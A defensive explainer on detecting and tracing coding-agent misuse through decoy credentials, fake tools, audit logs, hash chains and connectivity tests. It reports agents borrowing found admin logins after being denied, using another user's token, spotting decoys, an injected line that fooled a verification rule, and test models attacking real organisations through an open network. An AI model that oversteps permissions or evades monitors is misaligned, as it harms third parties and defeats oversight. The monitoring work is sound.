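How often a decoy sets off an alarm depends heavily on what counts as touching it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's login in a table of settings and gave small open models database work through accounts with limited rights. The login worked and had no alarm attached. In 4,032 trials, agents queried the table in 384, received the login in 106 and used it in 24, so an alarm on the table would have gone off 16 times as often as one on the use of the login. Under the scoring rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), reading a file that happens to contain somebody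 else's credential isn't misuse, but installing the credential where a later command will use it is.

In 23 of the 24 cases, the agent used the login after the database had denied one of its requests, and 18 of those involved a change the user had requested. In the one task that Kaya and colleagues designed as a temptation, the agents never found the login in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, they instead guessed at administrator accounts, with names such as "admin" and "root". A decoy account called "admin" would have caught many of these attempts, but a decoy in the settings table would have missed them all.

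Placement mattered in Ghifiardi's experiments too. In two early sessions, a model found a real key on a debugging page and took the protected records without touching any of the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one. Another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, but its instructions had told it where to look, so this is probably far above the usual rate. Removing the real key without adding a decoy also cut successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none, so the decoy added no measurable protection. Its use did identify the client responsible.

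Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, added three fake tools, five fake credentials and a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts, to AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. They then ran 512 attacks with planted instructions against each of four models. The fake tools raised 59 alarms with GPT-5-mini, 15 with GPT-4o-mini, 8 with DeepSeek-V3 and none with Llama 3.3. The fake credentials raised no alarms because the agents never browsed the files that held them. The list of approved values, which isn't a decoy, raised 105 to 127 alarms per model.

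AgentShield's main result, that it caught 90.7% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all of those on GPT-5-mini, is therefore mostly about the list. The number of successful attacks is also puzzling, because Rassul and Rashid report 125 on GPT-5-mini here but none in 512 runs without a defence. They presumably defined success in two ways.

Decoys did much better in an experiment by Tracebit (2026), a company that sells them. Ten models attacked a test cloud environment in a total of 951 runs, and Tracebit reports that decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of them, typically eight minutes before the first critical action. These agents set out to attack from the start, so the figure is weak evidence of how well decoys would detect a coding agent that goes astray during ordinary work.

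### How many alarms are real

Agents may call a tool that no task needs. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time when every tool on offer was irrelevant to the question. This casts doubt on two claims about fake tools. The company Decoy writes that its fake tools have zero false positives, which it calls "a mathematical property of the setup", because no legitimate task has a reason to call them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for fake tools for the same reason.

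Rassul and Rashid measured false alarms by running AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini. AgentShield raised no alarms in the 485 runs. Wilson's formula gives a 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate of 3.84/(485 + 3.84), or 0.79%, which would still allow 7,900 false alarms per million sessions. If repeated runs of a task nearly always give the same result, the effective sample is closer to 97, and the limit rises to 3.8%.

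Much smaller rates matter when misuse is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions involve misuse, that a decoy catches 3 of these, and that agents also touch it in 10 innocent sessions:

| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| No alarm | 7 | 999,980 | 999,987 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 0.001%, yet only 3 of the 13 alarms, or 23%, are real. In general, let π be the share of sessions that involve misuse, d the share of those that the decoy catches, and f the share of innocent sessions in which an agent touches it. The share of alarms that are real is

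πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Because π is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about intrusion alarms in general. In its example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would bother to respond.

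A vendor could fairly reply that 13 alarms in a million sessions are few enough to investigate, and that catching three cases of misuse is worth the effort. This is a better argument for decoys than the claim of zero false alarms, but it holds only if harmless sessions rarely touch a decoy. At the upper limit of AgentShield's false alarm rate, the three real alarms would be among about 7,900 false ones. To show that the rate is below 10 in a million, a tester would need about 384,000 harmless sessions without a single touch (3.84/0.00001).

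The absence of an alarm is hardly informative. The expected rate of misuse is 10 sessions per million overall and 7 per million among sessions without an alarm.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a false alarm. Decoy treats every call to its fake tools as proof of an active compromise. The agents that borrowed the administrator's login to make a requested change weren't following an attacker, but they used rights nobody had given them. A company will probably want to know about such cases and should count them separately from attacks and harmless exploration.

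### Objections and replies

Agents explore and tend to use what they find. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), seven agents had access to another user's token with no label identifying its owner, and each used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. One of Ghifiardi's agents was doing legitimate work and had the correct key in its instructions, but it used the fake key it had found instead and lost its access. *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client* (2026), from the vendor Tracebit, acknowledges that a company's approved agents will eventually trip a decoy and calls those alerts noise.

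Tracebit's remedy is to steer approved agents away from the decoys. A company that does this should check that an approved agent still sets off the alarm when a planted instruction has taken it over. Another remedy is to choose decoys that no harmless task could need. For example, one of AgentShield's fake tools has a name that openly describes sending data to an attacker. But such a tool hardly looks real, so it may catch fewer attacks.

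Capable agents may recognise decoys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) points out that an agent picking one credential at random from m real and k fake ones picks a fake with probability k/(m + k). In an invented example with seven real credentials and three fakes, that chance is 3 in 10. It can fall to almost nothing if the agent can tell real credentials from fakes. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems, and do so far more often when primed to look for them. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports that more capable models are harder to deceive.

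But agents that recognize a decoy don't always avoid it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on false evidence after naming the trap. In AgentShield's tests, agents called the fake tools 87 times despite text warning them that a tool was a trap. Suspecting that decoys are present may also deter agents. When Tracebit hinted at decoys, the rate at which attacking agents took full control fell from 20% to 3%. Still, the AgentShield result comes from models well behind today's best, and the deterrence result comes from a vendor. The objection that agents will recognize and avoid decoys will probably get stronger as models improve.

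Decoys also don't detect the misuse of real tools. If the invented agent publishes the company's source code as a package on the permitted site, it touches no decoy. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge the same gap for an attack that emails an already approved contact. Covering this gap requires other checks. Decoys can, however, expose an overlooked way around a restriction. In a demonstration by Thinkst, an organisation had disabled MCP, but a coding agent read the decoy's settings file and wrote its own commands to contact the server. When Thinkst asked the agent to call one of the server's tools, it did, and the alarm went off.

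Finally, a fake tool, unlike a fake credential or file, lengthens the list of tools from which the agent has to choose. *ToolMATH* (2026) measured the effect of adding five irrelevant tools to the ones a problem required. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.8% for Claude 4.6 and from 57.9% to 55.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and didn't change for GPT-5. Longer lists can do more harm. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), the mere presence of an unnecessary tool could stop a model from answering a question that it otherwise got right. Two or three fake tools seem unlikely to do a strong model much harm, and a company can easily check by running its usual tasks with and without them.

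### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Researchers also plant fake secrets in tests of agents. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives each fake secret a random ending so that testers can trace a leak to one task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in benchmarks, because an agent that repeats one must have read something off limits. In both cases the agent decides whether to touch the planted item, so the absence of an alert is as ambiguous as it is in live operation.

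A CI test of the alarm is different because the tester makes the touch happen, much as Anthropic decided when its paid testers would face a dangerous command. If no alarm follows, the alarm is broken. Ghifiardi's cloud experiment was a test of this kind, with 14 checks, and the invented company can adapt several of them. Its decoy is the fake password in the password file:

| What the test does | Expected result |
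|---|---|
| Makes the permitted calls from the company's table | No alarm |
| Tries to log in with the fake password from the agent's machine | An alarm that names the decoy and the session, which then loses its access |
| Continues a second session at the same time | The second session keeps its access |
| Sends a forged alarm about the second session | The system rejects it |
| Sends a copy of the earlier, genuine alarm | The system rejects it |

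A script should make the login attempt, since a live model might refuse to make it. The forged and copied alarms matter because anyone who could fake an alarm could shut down legitimate sessions.

CI should have its own decoys, with different values from the live ones, so that nobody mistakes a test for an incident. But the CI decoys may work even when a live decoy has failed, perhaps because the cloud provider has deleted the fake key or the alerts go to somebody who has left the company. Somebody should therefore trigger each live decoy on a fixed schedule, after warning the colleagues who would respond, and confirm that the alert reaches the person on duty.

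## Recording every tool call in an audit log

Anyone responding to a decoy's alarm needs to know what the agent did before and after it touched the decoy. Ordinary security software often can't show this, because a coding agent runs under the developer's account and its commands look like the developer's own. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, had this problem after it gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent called Cursor. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the log it built in response. In the two months after the rollout in May 2026, the log collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

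### From a tool call to a searchable record

Cursor can run a program at fixed points in its work, using the same kind of hooks that Prempti relies on. Elastic attached one script of about 280 lines to 13 of these points, including before and after a shell command, before a file read, after a file edit, and at the start and end of a session.

When a developer asks Cursor to run a project's tests, Cursor starts the script, passes it a description of the call and waits for a response before running the command. The script returns "allow", then writes the time, user, machine, model, session, tool and command as one line in a log file on the developer's machine. Another program, which Elastic already had on every machine, sends each new line to a central database that the security team can search. Cursor runs the script again after the command finishes. A successful shell command matches three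 of the 13 points, so 13 million events represent considerably fewer than 13 million tool calls, despite the article's title.

The script approves every tool call before it writes to disk, so a logging fault can't hold up the agent. Elastic chose to record calls rather than block them because developers tend to uninstall tools that slow them down. If the script crashes without replying, Cursor runs the call anyway, so the worst result of a fault is a missing line in the log, which is harmless for the developer but easy to overlook.

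With the records in one place, a single query can find every machine on which an agent read a private key file last week. Elastic was surprised to find that agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They also connected to more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which only one or two people used. Elastic's earlier list of these servers included only the ones people had remembered to mention.

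Searching the log for reads of credential files raises many more false alarms than a decoy does, because agents routinely open settings files that contain passwords. Elastic considers about four such reads a day normal for a machine, and suggests a closer look at 20 in an hour outside the project folder. The search does cover the real credentials, though, which a decoy doesn't.

### Installed scripts that recorded nothing

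Elastic's worst deployment problems were silent failures. Cursor splits the path of a hook script at spaces, so a script stored in the Mac folder "Application Support" never ran. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so on machines where it was already open, no events arrived even though the deployment software reported success. Elastic's software now detects a running copy of Cursor and prompts the user to restart it.

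Making one tool call on each machine and looking for its record in the central database would catch both faults. Elastic suggests a version of this test for Cursor's command-line program, but that test checks only the log file on the machine, so it would miss a failure to send records to the database.

The Linux machines needed a different method because Elastic had no software for managing them. Cursor's administration console can send a hook command to every enrolled copy of Cursor, but not the script that the command runs. Elastic therefore put the compressed script in the command itself, together with a cryptographic fingerprint. The command compares the installed script with the fingerprint and replaces the script if it is missing or out of date.

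Even a correctly installed script misses some actions. Hooks distributed through the console don't reach someone who logs in to Cursor with a personal account. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac can also alter the local log file before its lines reach the database. Like Prempti, the script receives the command that starts a program but no record of what the program then does. It also doesn't receive the user's prompt or the model's reasoning, so an action caused by a planted instruction looks like any other.

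### The fields that show whether a call was permitted

Elastic's records show what an agent did, but the fields it lists don't include a permission decision, a rule or an approval. To check a permission system, a log has to contain these too. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a format that covers them. A record in that spirit from the invented company might look like this:

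| Field | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | The coding agent, session 318, with its model and software versions |
| User | The developer who started the session |
| Tool and arguments | File editor, replace line 40 of billing/invoice.py |
| Decision | Allow |
| Rules in force | Version 12 |
| Approval | None |
| Effect | Line 40 changed, with fingerprints of the file before and after |

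Version 12 of the rules requires approval for every edit outside the agent's own project. The file belongs to a colleague's project and nobody approved the edit, so the permission system failed. But at 10:30 that morning the company had published version 13, which would have allowed the edit because it lets the agent edit the "billing" project freely during a joint clean-up.

If the record left out the rule version, a reader couldn't tell whether the edit was checked against version 12 or version 13. The edit came 12 minutes after version 13, but the agent's software may load new rules only when it restarts, as Cursor does with its hook settings. The decision "Allow" is correct under version 13 but a fault under version 12.

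A version number for the rules is enough only if the company keeps every old version and the machine used no other rules. Since developers add allow rules of their own, it is safer to record a fingerprint of all the rules in force, along with the permission mode. The approval field also needs to record more than whether the call was approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw, and they recommend a signature that ties the approval to the particular action.

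Their format also separates the call that the model proposed from what the software ran and what changed as a result. Patchwork's log revealed its unenforced denials because it recorded both decisions and completed calls. The logs of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, similarly record each permission decision and each tool result as separate events. If auto mode's classifier decided the call, the decision event also contains its verdict. A call that the classifier judged and blocked usually has a different label from one that Cowork denied because the classifier was unavailable, but a check that fails partway can also appear as "block". Anyone who estimates a false positive rate from such logs should count the two kinds of denial separately.

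Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what missing fields cost. They took recorded runs from three collections of agent tests and checked them automatically against rules about the order of events. One such rule is

for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of the 483 from STAC and 2 of the 571 from R-Judge. If a log contains no approvals, every destructive action breaks a rule that requires approval for such actions, so the check only flags risky kinds of action. Five rules of this type flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

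Where the runs recorded who received a payment, Kekatos and colleagues could use a better rule that flagged a transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also cut the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. The drop in false alarms came from only five of 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

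However, an attacker can exploit this rule. In a test, planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data let 94% of the flagged banking runs pass the check. This evasion stopped working once the check accepted only recipients returned by a lookup the agent had made. A log should therefore link each result to the call that produced it. It should also include timestamps, which none of the three collections had. Without them, nobody can check a rule such as "export data only if the customer consented within the past 24 hours".

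Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for future test collections, including an approval identifier and the state before and after each action. They leave out the rule version, presumably because their software applies its own rules instead of auditing an earlier decision.

A log of tool calls can also leave out information needed to explain a failure. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs. They detected 16.7% of the faults with a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% when the log also covered changes to the agent's memory and working context. They chose faults that their own format was designed to reveal, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary misuse. But one of these faults resembles a failure that can occur in Claude Code, where a user's instruction not to deploy is lost during a long conversation. The tool calls would show the deployment, but not that the instruction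 had disappeared.

### Completeness and integrity

A log is complete if it contains every event it is supposed to contain. It has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the software wrote them. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only integrity and list completeness as a non-goal.

The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain. A hash function H turns an entry of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different entry with the same fingerprint. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before it:

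previous(eᵢ) = H(eᵢ₋₁).

Here is an invented log with shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Tool call | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint a reader calculates for this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read shop/cart.py | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Edit billing/invoice.py | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Run the project's tests | a94b | 35d0 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "Edit shop/invoice.py" to hide the edit to the colleague's project. A reader who recalculates entry 2's fingerprint gets, say, e206, but entry 3 still contains a94b. The mismatch shows that entry 2 has changed.

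Removing entry 3, or entries 2 and 3, leaves no such trace, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. For the same reason, nobody can detect a change to the latest entry from the chain alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, and the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. The exceptions were the edit and the deletion of the final entry. Somebody who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 undetected by recalculating every fingerprint after it.

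The company can close these gaps by storing a copy of the latest fingerprint on a machine that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter. If the stored copy is "3 entries, 35d0", a log that ends with a94b is too short, and a rebuilt chain will end with a different fingerprint. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected, so the company has to make copies frequently.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint for each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. At one event per second, at most about 100 seconds of entries lack a published fingerprint at any time. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they write that a hash chain on write-once storage is sufficient, so the invented company doesn't need a blockchain.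 The cost of the rest of the design is not a major obstacle. It used 512 bytes per event in their tests, so Elastic's 13 million events would take up about 7 GB.

None of this reveals an event that the software never recorded. If the edit to billing/invoice.py had bypassed the logging script, the test run would have become entry 2 and stored 7c1e, and the chain would still have been valid. An outside copy would have matched the incomplete log. Numbering the entries doesn't help either if the software assigns the numbers after the event has been lost. The numbering in Cowork's logs also restarts when a paused session resumes, so a repeated number isn't evidence of a fault.

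Some gaps in an audit log arise because the product doesn't record every kind of session. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that a compliance record that previously covered chats now also includes sessions with the company's agents. The first version leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company has to compare such exclusions with how its staff actually use the agent. It should also switch on recording before giving anyone access, because Anthropic warns in its training material that the missing period can't be filled in later.

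### File accesses missing from Copilot's log

In July 2025, an employee of the security-training company Pistachio was testing software that used the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. When Copilot summarised a file for a user, the log normally recorded that Copilot had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that for some requests, Copilot returned the summary but the log didn't name the file. This could happen by accident, or a user could cause it deliberately.

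Nobody had altered an entry, so a hash chain would not have detected the fault. A test with an ordinary request for a summary would have missed it too, because the fault depended on how the user worded the request. According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by August 2025, but told Pistachio it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test in which the repaired log did list the files. The repair didn't restore the missing entries, and customers who never heard of the fault had no reason to distrust their older logs.

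A related fault in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, affected the logging of changes that people made to the agents, rather than the agents' own tool calls. The security company Datadog found it by creating an agent, carrying out actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and looking for the records 24 hours later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change were missing from the logs. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement and switched off the logging of its conversations without leaving a record of either change.

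Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that all four kinds of change appeared in the log. In November two were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said that it couldn't reproduce the problem. A single successful test therefore doesn't show that a log will stay complete. The example company can repeat Datadog's method in CI by checking that each of the twelve calls in its table, including the blocked ones, produces a record in the central database with the right decision and rule version.

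### Comparing the log with an independent record

A test covers only the calls that somebody thought of making. To look for missing entries in normal operation, the company can use reconciliation, which compares the agent's log with a record from a separate system, such as a network filter or a database. The comparison can show actions that happened without an entry in the agent's log, as well as logged actions that are missing from the independent record.

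Suppose the company compares a week of package downloads, matching the records by machine, address and time:

| | Downloads |
|---|---|
| In both records | 209 |
| Only in the network filter's record | 3 |
| Only in the agent's log | 2 |

One of the three unlogged downloads was a package that a developer fetched by hand. The other two came from a script the agent had written, whose actions the logging hook couldn't track. The two downloads without a network connection used copies already stored on the machine. Most mismatches will have similarly ordinary explanations, but the company would want to know about the script.

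The comparison is much easier if the agent has its own account, because nobody has to work out whether the agent or the developer made a connection. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 17% of surveyed organisations give each agent its own identity.

The independent record must not depend on the same hook as the agent's log, and it must cover the action in question. A network filter can't detect a script reading the password file, because reading a local file makes no network connection. The company needs the operating system's record of file accesses to detect that.

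A less detailed record can still help narrow down what is missing from a log. For the period when Copilot Studio's log was incomplete, Datadog Security Labs recommends searching Microsoft's sign-in records, which can identify who was using the product but not what each person changed. Elastic recommends comparing its log with an inventory of installed software, because a machine that has Cursor but sends no events may have lost its hooks.

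Somebody also has to review the records in time. Anthropic had the transcripts of its 141,006 test runs but found the incidents in them only later, when it reviewed them. It discovered the false police tip long after Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent it.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

Several security companies commissioned surveys on this in 2026. Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems, commissioned the first survey in the table below, and Help Net Security reported on it. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey by Salt Security, and Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* covers one by Delinea, which sells identity-security software.

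| Commissioned by | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Delinea | IT and security leaders | 36% can always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it |
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK | 1 in 8 can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago |
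| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | 12.5% can consistently trace a complete path across all their agents |

The results range from 12.5% to 49%, mostly because the questions differ. It is easier to see an action today than to reconstruct it a month later. All four companies sell products for the problem they measured, and the figures are self-reported. Illumio's respondents were much less confident about seeing every action than about visibility in general, so even the 49% may be too high.

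A company can test its audit log by choosing a random tool call from 30 days ago and timing how long it takes someone to fill in every field of a record like the one above. In Salt Security's survey, more than six in ten respondents thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least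 six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had come into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as toys.

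Writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the invented company's coding agent probably falls outside these rules, though an agent that ranked its job applicants would be covered. Even where the Act applies, Article 12 doesn't cover permission rules or their versions, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A log could therefore probably meet the legal requirement without showing whether a particular tool call was permitted.

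### The privacy cost of full logging

A complete log of a coding agent is also a detailed record of how each developer works. Elastic restricts its log to the small team that runs it. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search it and why. Elastic reports that nobody objected to the idea itself.

Elastic also says that the script doesn't log file contents, prompts or the model's responses. This is worth checking before copying the design, because the script stores the original description that Cursor sends with each event, including any fields that Cursor adds later. Elastic counts this as an advantage because it loses no new data. But a change by Cursor could put sensitive material into the log without anyone at Elastic deciding to collect it, and commands can also contain passwords.

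A log that leaves out content can still identify people. Cowork can export metadata only, but Anthropic warns that this still includes the paths of the folders a user connects and, for users with Anthropic accounts, their email addresses. A folder name such as "redundancies" could itself reveal sensitive information. Detailed records also have legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a law firm's warning that if a log shows Copilot opening a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file.

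Privacy and legal concerns already limit what companies record. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 heads of security, commissioned by the security company Trellix. The survey covered incidents involving staff and other trusted users, and most respondents count AI agents among these users. Respondents most often named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting such incidents (46%).

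However, investigators can't answer some of the most important questions from a log that leaves out content. For example, they need to read what a user wrote to check whether auto mode's classifier mistook it for consent. They also can't trace an action to a planted instruction if the log contains only the tool's name.

The company can keep the content without letting everybody read it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the chained log contains only a fingerprint of the content. The software encrypts the content itself with a separate key for each event and stores it elsewhere. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys for those three. The company can also make old content unreadable by destroying its keys, which leaves the chain valid. It has to destroy the batch's master key too, since anyone who held it could derive the others again. Bindschaedler and colleagues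 leave open whether this counts as deletion under European data protection law.

A plain hash gives little protection to a short value such as an email address, because someone could hash every employee's address and look for a match. For the fixed identifiers in a log, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

The invented company could sensibly keep the decision, rule version and effect of every call for six months, but delete the encrypted prompts and file contents after 30 days unless an alarm or a mismatch gives a reason to keep them longer. The developers' managers shouldn't hold the decryption keys.

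## Network isolation that was specified but not verified

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its old test transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and Anthropic had told the models in each prompt that they had none. In fact the connection was open, which a short script could have detected before the tests began.

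### Three tests with an open connection

Anthropic was using capture-the-flag challenges to measure how well its models can attack computer systems. In these challenges, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because those filters would have hidden what the models can do.

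A misconfiguration had left machines in these environments connected to the internet. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then accessed more of that company's infrastructure. In the third test, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

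The specification required a sealed network, which was right for a model practising attacks, but the running environment let traffic out. The prompt only described the network, so it couldn't stop that traffic. It didn't restrict the model either, since Anthropic had set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. A model that believed the description also had a reason to treat every machine it reached as part of the exercise.

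Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and writes that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. When two organisations share the work, each can assume that the other has closed the network. Either can check that assumption by trying to make a connection, but not by rereading the specification.

### A connectivity test

In the negative test, a script inside the environment tries to contact an outside server that the tester controls. This happens before a run starts, and the launcher refuses to start the run if anything gets through. It should also refuse if the script crashes or returns no result.

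The tester should own the server, so that the test bothers nobody else and the tester can check what arrived instead of relying on the script's report. Some faulty filters let a request out and block only the reply, so the script reports a failed connection even though data has left. A fresh random value in each request lets the tester match each arrival to a particular run.

For a test environment like Anthropic's, the full set of checks might look like this:

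| Where the script runs | What it tries | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine where the agent starts | Contact the tester's server by name | Nothing arrives, not even the request to look up the name |
| The same machine | Contact the server by its numerical address | Nothing arrives |
| The same machine | Contact the server through any go-between on the network, such as one that supplies software packages | Nothing arrives |
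| Every other machine that the agent could get into | All of the above | Nothing arrives |
| The machine where the agent starts | Contact the exercise's target, and the model itself | Both respond |
| An ordinary machine with internet access | Contact the tester's server | The request arrives |

The fourth row matters because an agent in such an exercise is supposed to move from one machine to another. Anthropic writes that the misconfiguration affected the machines Claude accessed during the evaluation, so a test from Claude's starting point alone might have passed. For the same reason, testing a copy of the environment, or the computer that hosts it, isn't enough.

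The last two rows are positive controls. The final one is there because every negative test will pass when the tester's server is down, even if the network is open.

The script should repeat the checks before every run because a network filter can work in one run and fail in the next. If the filter failed to load in one start out of 200, a single check before 1,000 runs would have a 99.5% chance of passing, and about five of the runs would then start with an open network. A filter can also fail partway through a run, so the script should repeat the checks at intervals during long runs such as Anthropic's, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

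The invented company needs a slightly different version, because its agent is allowed to contact the package site. At the start of each session, the script should confirm that the package site responds and the tester's server doesn't. The check in row 10 of the company's table is similar but runs only in CI, so it would miss a developer's machine that started without its network filter.

### What the transcripts revealed, and when

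On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. This prompted Anthropic, which had not found its own incidents through routine checks, to begin reviewing its transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs of internet access, and identified all three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months before the review.

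Until then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling easily misses rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs contained an attack on a real organisation. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. A connectivity test avoids this problem because it fails in every run with an open network, even if the model never uses the connection.

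The July review was incomplete too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search had missed some from environments with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had made its task impossible by accidentally disabling its own target. After eight failed attempts to exit, it attacked a stranger's machine and viewed one person's personal information. A test at the start of the run would have caught the open network, but not the broken target, because the model broke it later.

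Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. Under the six-month limit suggested above for the invented company's log, the records would already have gone.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

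The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small positive control. With no misses in four, Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 3.84/(4 + 3.84), or 49%, on the share of such incidents that the search would miss. Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider search, so they weren't a blind test. The size of the search is reassuring only if the first scan detects most of the ways internet access can appear in a transcript.

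METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. It initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Before the investigation began, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a METR report on Anthropic from 5 November is separate from this investigation.

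### The changes announced in August

On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with a list of practices that outside testers must commit to and that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the environment may have only one outside connection, to the model, and the tester has to verify this before every evaluation. This is less strict than checking before every run, since one evaluation can consist of thousands of runs. The tester should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. People watch the attempt closely, with the internet off and ideally a second sandbox around the first. This exercise is too slow to repeat before each run, but it can reveal routes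 that the author of a connectivity test didn't think of.

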